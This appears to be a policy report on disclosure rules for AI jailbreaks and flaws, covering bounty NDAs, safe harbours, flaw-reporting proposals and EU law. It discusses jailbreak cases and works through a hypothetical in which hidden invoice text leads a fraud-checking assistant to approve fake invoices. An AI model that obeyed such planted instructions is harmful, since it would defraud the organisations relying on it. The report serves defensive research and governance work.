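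The announcements do not say when a participant may publish. In its ordinary bug bounty terms on HackerOne, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to tell any third party that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may, and it sets no time limit for that confirmation. Some bounties for jailbreaks involving biological risks require confidentiality agreements.

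Read literally, "third party" would include a government. Anthropic has promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. If the same wording applied to cyber jailbreaks, the government would normally hear about one from Anthropic, along with Anthropic's view of its severity. That might prevent another surprise like the one in June, but a researcher who thought Anthropic was understating a danger would need permission to tell officials.

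### Acting before anyone agrees on the severity

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can set a publication date, but it can't make a vendor withdraw a product. Once Jassy spoke to Bessent, any schedule Amazon and Anthropic might have agreed on no longer mattered. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Commerce Department acted the next day without a review by other agencies, and that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress none was required.

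There is a reasonable case for moving that fast. If the jailbreak had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, attackers could have used each extra day to find serious flaws in other companies' software, and they would have kept those findings after the model was withdrawn. Officials couldn't rule this out on Anthropic's word alone, since the company had an obvious interest in a low rating.

But the suspension also harmed users. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, and organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair their own flaws lost access for two weeks or longer. If Anthropic's later tests are right, attackers could still get the same results from other models during that time.

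The government could have reduced the risk of either mistake by asking for a temporary restriction first. Anthropic might have been able to send all requests to repair code to Opus 4.8 for a few days while CAISI repeated Amazon's tests on weaker models and then tried harder code. This would have annoyed programmers. Whether Anthropic could have made that change within hours is unknown. If it could, officials would have had time to find out how serious the jailbreak was before deciding whether to withdraw the model.

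Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. People who find flaws might also hesitate to report them to officials if reporting a minor jailbreak can cause every user to lose access to a product.

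## Confidentiality terms in AI bug bounties, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI pay researchers for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may have to stay silent for as long as the vendor wishes, even after it fixes the flaw, whereas an ordinary embargo ends on an agreed date or soon after the fix.

### What participants agree to

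Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires researchers to sign an NDA to join, so they agree to confidentiality before finding anything. Anthropic gives accepted applicants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with its latest safeguards. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent".

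The rule does not distinguish between findings Anthropic accepts and those it rejects, so it apparently also covers a jailbreak that earns no reward. Anthropic may use, share and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely. It also wants them to report jailbreaks that are already public, and its published terms contain no exception for discussing those.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) all contain the same sentence: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Completions are the model's answers. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned these separate rounds into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The announcement requires an NDA but does not describe its scope. Earlier applicants did not have to apply again, which suggests that the terms are similar.

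Neither company's public pages give an end date. The contracts that participants sign may contain one, or exceptions that the public pages leave out.

### What happens to rejected and repaired findings

Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, and OpenAI runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd. Both platforms have standard rules, which a vendor can replace with its own.

Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, which it updated in July 2026, a researcher can ask to publish a report once the vendor has closed it. The result depends on which setting the vendor chose:

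- **Default.** A repaired flaw becomes public within 30 days unless either side objects. If the vendor closed the report for another reason, for example as a duplicate or as "Not Applicable", both sides have to agree.
- **Mutual agreement.** The vendor has to approve. If it ignores the request for 180 days despite regular reminders, the researcher may publish, unless the programme's own policy forbids it.
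- **Disabled.** The researcher may not publish any report, including a rejected one.

Private programmes require strict non-disclosure by default, and HackerOne advises anyone who intends to publish not to join them.

A rejected report is therefore harder to publish than a repaired one. Project Zero, by contrast, publishes a flaw when the vendor says it won't fix it. The 180-day rule helps only if the vendor stays silent, so a vendor can block publication permanently by refusing. A vendor can also prevent the researcher from asking to publish at all by never closing the report.

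Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* are stricter and make every submission, even a duplicate or out-of-scope one, the vendor's confidential information unless the programme has different rules. Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure for new public programmes, but researchers still need the vendor's explicit permission to publish. If the rules are unclear, they should assume they may not. Researchers who want to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw should report it directly to the vendor.

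That advice could have mattered to David Kuszmar. OpenAI reportedly referred him to Bugcrowd about his "Time Bandit" jailbreak. A July 2024 copy of OpenAI's security bounty rules applied Bugcrowd's standard terms and told researchers not to submit problems with models through Bugcrowd. If those rules still applied in November, Kuszmar could have lost the right to publish by submitting a report that OpenAI would have rejected as out of scope. He took the jailbreak to CERT/CC, which published it.

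### How other programmes compare

Anthropic is more permissive about ordinary security flaws, which researchers may publish once it confirms in writing. Its May 2026 HackerOne terms also include a promise never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to every AI company affected.

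Jailbreaks fall outside both sets of rules. A bounty participant therefore needs Anthropic's consent to tell other companies that a jailbreak also works on their models, although Anthropic encourages anyone who finds a software bug in several companies' products to tell all of them.

OpenAI's security bounty requires secrecy until the company authorises publication, "typically within 90 days", according to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, a second-hand summary. OpenAI also has a public bounty that covers safety problems, such as an agent taking a harmful action, but not jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company as saying it sometimes runs private bounties too.

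According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Google's bounty for abuse risks also excluded jailbreaks.

| Programme or platform | Jailbreaks | When the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Accepted | With Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted | No date given, and an NDA applies |
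| Anthropic's security bounty | Excluded | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| OpenAI's security bounty | Excluded | After OpenAI authorises it |
| Google's abuse bounty | Excluded | After reasonable notice |
| HackerOne's default setting | Vendor decides | Within 30 days for repaired flaws, unless either side objects |
| Bugcrowd's standard terms | Vendor decides | With the vendor's consent |

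### What critics object to

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the jailbreak NDAs protect vendors' reputations more than they protect the public. They contrast these agreements with the older practice of an embargo lasting a few months, during which the finder could still privately warn others who were affected.

In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a USENIX talk from August 2025, technology lawyer Kendra Albert made a similar argument about bug bounties in general. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise in which researchers accepted temporary secrecy and vendors accepted eventual publication. Albert pointed out that some bounties now require secrecy without ever allowing publication. Albert thinks contract law limits when vendors can enforce such terms, and wants platforms to ban them.

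Researchers were complaining about confidentiality terms in bug bounties before AI companies adopted them. Schneier's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* quotes a researcher who had found a flaw in the video-calling program Zoom and objected that bounty platforms "aren't holding companies to a 90-day disclosure deadline".

The NDAs can also stop participants from warning other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on that company's model. A single jailbreak can affect many vendors, as in CERT/CC's 2025 case, where one worked on eight services. Vendors can pass on such findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the participant may never learn whether they did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also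 want participants to be free to notify governments.

Their third complaint is that vendors grade the reports themselves. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and pays according to its "sole criteria and discretion". A low grade saves the vendor money and spares it the embarrassment of admitting to a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's test for GPT-5.5 was clearer, since it required a single prompt to get answers to all five biological questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. But OpenAI still decided whether the answers were good enough.

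Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. He reports that these developers dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings and set their own repair schedules, even though it has personal contacts at the companies. FAR.AI would benefit if outside testers had more influence, but it has also seen more of these disputes than most.

Katie Moussouris objects to researchers giving up their right to speak before they know whether they will be paid. On her company's website, she asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling" an organisation about its flaws. She was writing about bounty platforms in general, but her objection also fits OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round, where every participant had to sign one and only the first to clear all five questions could win the $25,000.

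Moussouris adds in Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* that paying the first finder for silence gives later finders, who earn nothing, a reason to publish. She also says some companies use NDAs to hide flaws they never repair. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI does this, but if either did, its terms would make it hard for participants to reveal it.

Confidentiality terms may also discourage skilled people from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one commenter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty who was interested in the work but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few online comments can't show how many researchers stayed away because of the NDA.

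### The case for secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working jailbreak for weapons information is dangerous. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack plans, so a published jailbreak could reach people already trying to use one.

The biological questions also need protection. They show which information a vendor considers most dangerous, and the vendor may want to reuse them to test later models.

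Participants get something in return for their silence. Anthropic offers up to $35,000, compared with $15,000 in its 2024 round. Both that round and the 2025 round described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* let participants test safeguards before their release. A company can reasonably ask people not to describe a defence it showed them privately. Participants also get permission to attempt attacks for which they could otherwise lose their accounts.

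Britain's NCSC has acknowledged that invite-only programmes make risks easier to manage. But in a passage that Parsons quotes, it suggests the best arrangement may be a programme open to everyone, with extra access for trusted testers.

These are good reasons to keep the prompts, harmful answers and test questions secret, possibly forever, but much weaker reasons to hide that someone got past the safeguards or how long the vendor took to respond.

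Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would let researchers tell governments and other affected vendors about a flaw, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to handle the reports.

Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 doesn't require an NDA and lets participants tell other vendors, but it doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government suspended the model. Anthropic could argue that biological misuse is more dangerous and harder to defend against, which would justify stricter rules about a jailbreak's text but wouldn't explain why participants need permission to say that a repaired jailbreak existed.

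### The legal position of researchers who decline

A researcher who refuses to sign the bounty's confidentiality terms is freer to publish but must still accept the vendor's ordinary terms of service to open an account. Those terms usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, whatever the purpose.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check whether every suspension was unfair. In the case it describes, the image generator Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it copied other people's work. Replacing the accounts could quickly cost hundreds of dollars.

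Researchers can avoid suspension by downloading a model and testing it on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues gave this as one reason Meta's Llama models were popular in such research. But those tests can't show how well a hosted service's filters work.

In the United States, vendors could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to a prompt typed into a chatbot, but OpenAI has already alleged that *The New York Times*'s tests of its model were hacking, as part of its attempt to have the newspaper's lawsuit dismissed.

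Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers acting in good faith:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would not sue, would treat the research as authorised access, and would waive any terms of service that forbade it.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts. It would offer an appeal with clear reasons and restore any account it had wrongly suspended.

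In return, researchers would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The public terms of the jailbreak bounties set no end date for secrecy. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company should not be the sole judge of whether someone acted in good faith.

Malicious users could pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on a person's conduct, which that person would have to justify afterwards. Universities or other independent bodies could vet people in advance for access to accounts.

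Longpre and colleagues say disclosure policies usually include special criteria for the most dangerous exploits. Their suggested wording doesn't specify any, so the usual 90-day deadline could apply even to a weapons jailbreak that still works.

A company's promise also can't prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne wants companies to offer similar protection for AI research, including work on unintended behaviour that may not look like traditional security testing.

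### Protections since 2024

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research, but Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictive terms, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim. Adoption is optional, and each company's promise covers only its own systems, so someone checking whether a jailbreak works on five vendors' models would need protection from all five.

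In its ordinary security terms, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith, but it decides who qualifies. The terms put jailbreaks out of scope, so a jailbreak researcher can't be sure the promise applies.

Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by e-mail from people outside its bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that such researchers have no safe way to report a jailbreak directly to developers, at least if "safe" means private. The e-mail route offers no stated reward or clear legal protection, and a company may not reply, as xAI did not when Barton-Cooper sent a report to its safety address. But a researcher who hasn't signed an NDA can use the first e-mail to propose a date for publishing a general account, before agreeing to any secrecy.

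## Proposals for disclosure rules suited to AI flaws, 2024 to 2026

A researcher who declines an NDA can propose a publication date, but AI vendors have no common rules for responding to that date. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and British officials proposed several ways of handling AI flaws. These proposals mostly cover who should receive and judge a report, and much less when the researcher may publish it.

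### From "vulnerability" to "flaw"

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses "flaw" instead of "vulnerability" for unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". "Vulnerability" is an awkward word for failures that involve no attack. In two cases in the AI Incident Database, for example, lawyers gave courts documents citing legal cases that chatbots had invented.

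Under this proposal, the vendor first has to define a model's intent and scope in a model card, a public document that describes the model. The intent covers what the model is for and how well it should work. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise that the detector will flag at most one harmless file in 1,000. The scope lists what the vendor doesn't promise, including known problems it can't or won't fix within a year.

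A researcher then submits examples of inputs and outputs that seem to violate the card. The vendor can reject the report because the examples don't support the claim, the behaviour is out of scope, or the researcher picked an unrepresentative sample. The researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the vendor won't publish. Cattell and colleagues write that in ordinary coordinated disclosure, a researcher whose report the vendor rejects can only argue the case in public.

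A single mistake usually doesn't count as a flaw. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use to the vendor, but an easy method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Requiring more than one example suits flaws that vendors measure by success rate. It suits a prompt injection that steals access keys less well, since one working demonstration should be enough for the vendor to act. Cattell and colleagues do accept that some outputs are so bad that a single example is enough.

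The scope rule could also let vendors exclude prompt injection. In one of the proposal's sample exclusions, the card for a language model without protections puts prompt injection out of scope. Cattell and colleagues limit such exclusions with a "common use" clause, which would bring a use of the model into scope once enough people had adopted it, though they leave the threshold open. The panel could also decide that a harmful problem should become public even though it is out of scope. An exclusion in a public card is at least more useful to customers than a private won't-fix ruling, because they can read it before they buy.

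### The trial at DEF CON

Cattell and colleagues planned a trial for August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, and *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a filter called WildGuard. The organisers deliberately gave the system a model card with claims it couldn't meet. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

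The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reports showed one example of a known weakness and no wider pattern. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. But participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, so by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for those. Both decisions frustrated one security engineer, but he went on to demonstrate broader failures and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

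The reports led mainly to changes in the model card. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The card could be read as allowing this use, so the judges added an exclusion for it. McGregor and colleagues believe this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. They did not measure the effect, and users who don't read the card would still get the same answers.

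The reports also helped the judges find a fault in how the two programs worked together. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse and did not block the answer. A card for either program alone would not have revealed this problem, which supports Cattell and colleagues' view that a card should describe the whole system.

The trial did not test the independent panel, because the judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner on OLMo's safety, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants make their case. Longpre and colleagues later wrote that an independent panel had mediated disputes, but the judges' own account is better evidence. The trial also had no embargo. McGregor and colleagues concluded that what to disclose, and "on what timeline", was still an open question.

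### Sending one report to everyone affected

FLARE-AI, the reporting website built by Longpre and colleagues, addresses the problem that people who find flaws may not know whom to tell. Its designers decided to accept every kind of flaw, drawing on an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

The form first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could misuse the flaw, and whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can fill up to 30.

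FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the products named in the report. The reporter chooses among AI developers, public databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC, and the site sends each one a machine-readable copy. It does not store reports by default. For flaws that affect several vendors, Longpre and colleagues rely on CERT/CC's existing procedures and also cite Vultron, a formal model of disclosure among many parties.

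Reporters can include a publication plan in their report. A sample report, based on the 2024 attack that copied a model's final layer, gives the timeline as "Short-term (1-30 days)", though vendors had about three months in the real case. The plan describes what the reporter intends but doesn't commit anyone to a date. It still helps recipients, who told Longpre and colleagues that they need it to decide which reports to handle first. Across the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only CERT/CC and Google asked for it.

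The evidence for FLARE-AI so far comes from its design stage. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, and some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Their comments led to practical improvements, such as an "unknown" option for people who couldn't identify the model. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave date its release to July 2026 and say that it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

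Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would do more than pass reports on. It would:

1. **Accept reports all year**, after checking who is submitting them.
2. **Grade their severity** by a common standard, with help from outside specialists.
3. **Notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once**, under an embargo that allows reasonable time for a fix.
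4. **Help the researcher publish afterwards**, pay a bounty and release statistics on how long each model's flaws took to fix.

The clearinghouse could also store shared examples securely, so that a jailbreak found in one company's model could help train another company's filter. Notifying everyone at once would avoid the uneven notice that vendors got in CERT/CC's 2025 case. The statistics would let the public compare vendors' response times without seeing any jailbreak text.

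Nobody has built the clearinghouse, and its independence would be hard to protect because AI companies would fund the bounties and help write the severity standard, perhaps starting from the scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 suspension. A collection of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues mention this danger for any system that gathers flaws in one place, and avoiding it is one advantage of not storing reports.

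All these routes depend on vendors being able to handle the reports they receive. *From bugs to bypasses*, written by the AI Security Institute with Britain's NCSC and published on 2 September 2025, is mainly about this ability. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that *From bugs to bypasses* covers both programmes that pay for reports of safeguard bypasses and those that accept them without paying. According to Rowe, developers should have mature security and disclosure processes before starting either.

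Under the principles listed by Infosecurity Magazine, a developer should define what counts as success, deal with weaknesses it already knows about before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique number. Bypasses include indirect prompt injection as well as jailbreaks, according to a passage quoted by Parsons.

The NCSC and AISI warned that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left several hard questions for further research, including how to judge severity, how to mitigate a bypass, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic had started jailbreak bounties before the principles came out, so those programmes are not evidence that the advice works.

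### How the proposals compare

| Question | Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | NCSC and AISI principles | FLARE-AI | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock? | No clock, though the vendor's review starts with the report | No rule listed | The reporter's own plan | Notice to all affected companies |
| What stops it? | No rule, but the system keeps retesting accepted flaws | Mitigation left for research | The reporter decides | The end of a "reasonable" embargo |
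| Who settles a dispute? | An independent panel | No rule listed | Nobody, unless a coordinator steps in | The clearinghouse, on severity |
| Who else is told? | The panel, if there is an appeal | Sharing between companies left for research | Recipients the reporter selects | Other companies and governments |
| What is published if no fix exists? | A known problem in the model card, or more if the panel advises it | No rule listed | Whatever the reporter chooses | Statistics, with no clear rule for the researcher's account |

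The clearinghouse comes closest to having a deadline, because its embargo has to end. But "reasonable time to fix" is hard to apply when a vendor can only reduce a flaw, not remove it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA for bounties, which allows a general account after an agreed period. This would also work for the clearinghouse if someone set the period in advance.

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is the most useful when a vendor denies there is a problem, and FLARE-AI is the easiest way to reach several vendors. A researcher could use the two together but would still need to set a publication date some other way.

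### One prompt injection under two proposals

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to check incoming invoices for fraud. A researcher finds that hidden text in a fake invoice makes the assistant approve it in 40 of 100 tries. As in Thacker's security-log example, there is no outgoing message to block. On day 50 the vendor releases a retrained model. The original text now works in 2 of 100 tries, but a reworded version works in 15.

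Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the result depends first on the model card. If the card excludes prompt injection, the vendor rejects the report and the researcher appeals to a panel. The panel could decide that checking invoices is now a common use, or recommend publication anyway, but it has no deadline for doing either.

If the card states that the assistant ignores instructions inside invoices, the 40 successful attacks clearly violate that promise. The reworded attack shows that the violation continues after day 50. The panel can settle that argument, but the proposal has no rule for when a continuing flaw becomes public.

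The vendor could also change the card to say that hidden text may mislead the assistant, much as OLMo's judges excluded legal advice. Customers who read the new card could start checking large invoices themselves. But the attack would work as well as before, and the researcher still wouldn't know when to publish the details.

**With FLARE-AI**, the researcher answers that no harm has occurred but that criminals could use the flaw. They choose to send the report to the assistant's vendor, the model supplier and CERT/CC, and say they plan to publish within 30 days. The vendor asks for 60 days, and the model supplier doesn't reply. FLARE-AI has delivered all three reports but provides no way to decide between 30 and 60 days.

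If CERT/CC takes the case, its usual policy sets publication for day 45, five days before the retrained model is ready. CERT/CC can make exceptions, so it might wait for the new model. If it doesn't take the case, the researcher has to decide alone when to publish. In either case, nobody has agreed whether a 15% success rate counts as a fix.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does set firm time limits, but they apply to manufacturers' reports to authorities. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting:

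| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available | Within a month |

Manufacturers submit these reports through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. TechTarget says the duty also covers open-source software stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, from 11 September. But ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says the duty will extend to stewards "once applicable", and ENISA is the better source because it runs the website.

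Most private reports from researchers would not trigger these duties. TechTarget defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that attackers have used in a real attack, so a flaw patched before anyone exploits it doesn't qualify. If a flaw has been exploited, the reporting period starts when the manufacturer learns of the attack. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *CRA reporting obligations* that a customer complaint or a media report can start this period. A researcher's e-mail with evidence of real attacks presumably would too.

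Manufacturers have to handle vulnerabilities only while they support a product, but their duty to report continues afterwards, according to Commission guidance from July 2026 cited by Addleshaw Goddard. A company that had stopped supporting an old coding agent might therefore have to report attacks on it to the authorities without having to fix the flaw.

How far the Act reaches hosted AI is less clear. A coding agent or browser that customers install fits the description of a product with digital elements fairly easily. A chatbot that people use only through a website is a harder case. The answer may depend on whether the vendor's servers count as a separate service or as part of a product, such as a phone app that can't work without them. A vendor could therefore have a reporting duty for one version of an assistant but not for another that uses the same model.

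The first two deadlines are workable for a prompt injection that attackers are using, because they run from when the vendor learns of the attacks. The 14-day deadline has the same weakness as a disclosure deadline that depends on a fix. It never starts if the vendor never has a corrective measure, and if a filter counts as one, it could expire while reworded attacks still work. The one-month limit for severe incidents avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a repair.

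The Act's broader duties will apply from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). Cattell and colleagues note that the Act also requires software manufacturers to adopt a coordinated disclosure process. That should give more researchers somewhere to send a report, though a vendor can have such a process without agreeing to a publication date.

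The EU AI Act has a separate rule, Article 73, which Longpre and colleagues cite. It provides for reports of incidents involving high-risk AI systems, so a researcher's discovery of a jailbreak in an ordinary chatbot would not necessarily lead to a report. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports in the form that the EU AI Office or other regulators require, although some of the organisations it sends reports to can forward them.

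A report to an authority also serves a different purpose from an advisory. The authority can use an early warning to look for attacks elsewhere, and the vendor can leave out details it doesn't have yet. But filing a report within 24 hours doesn't give deployers instructions for protecting themselves or set a date for the researcher to publish.
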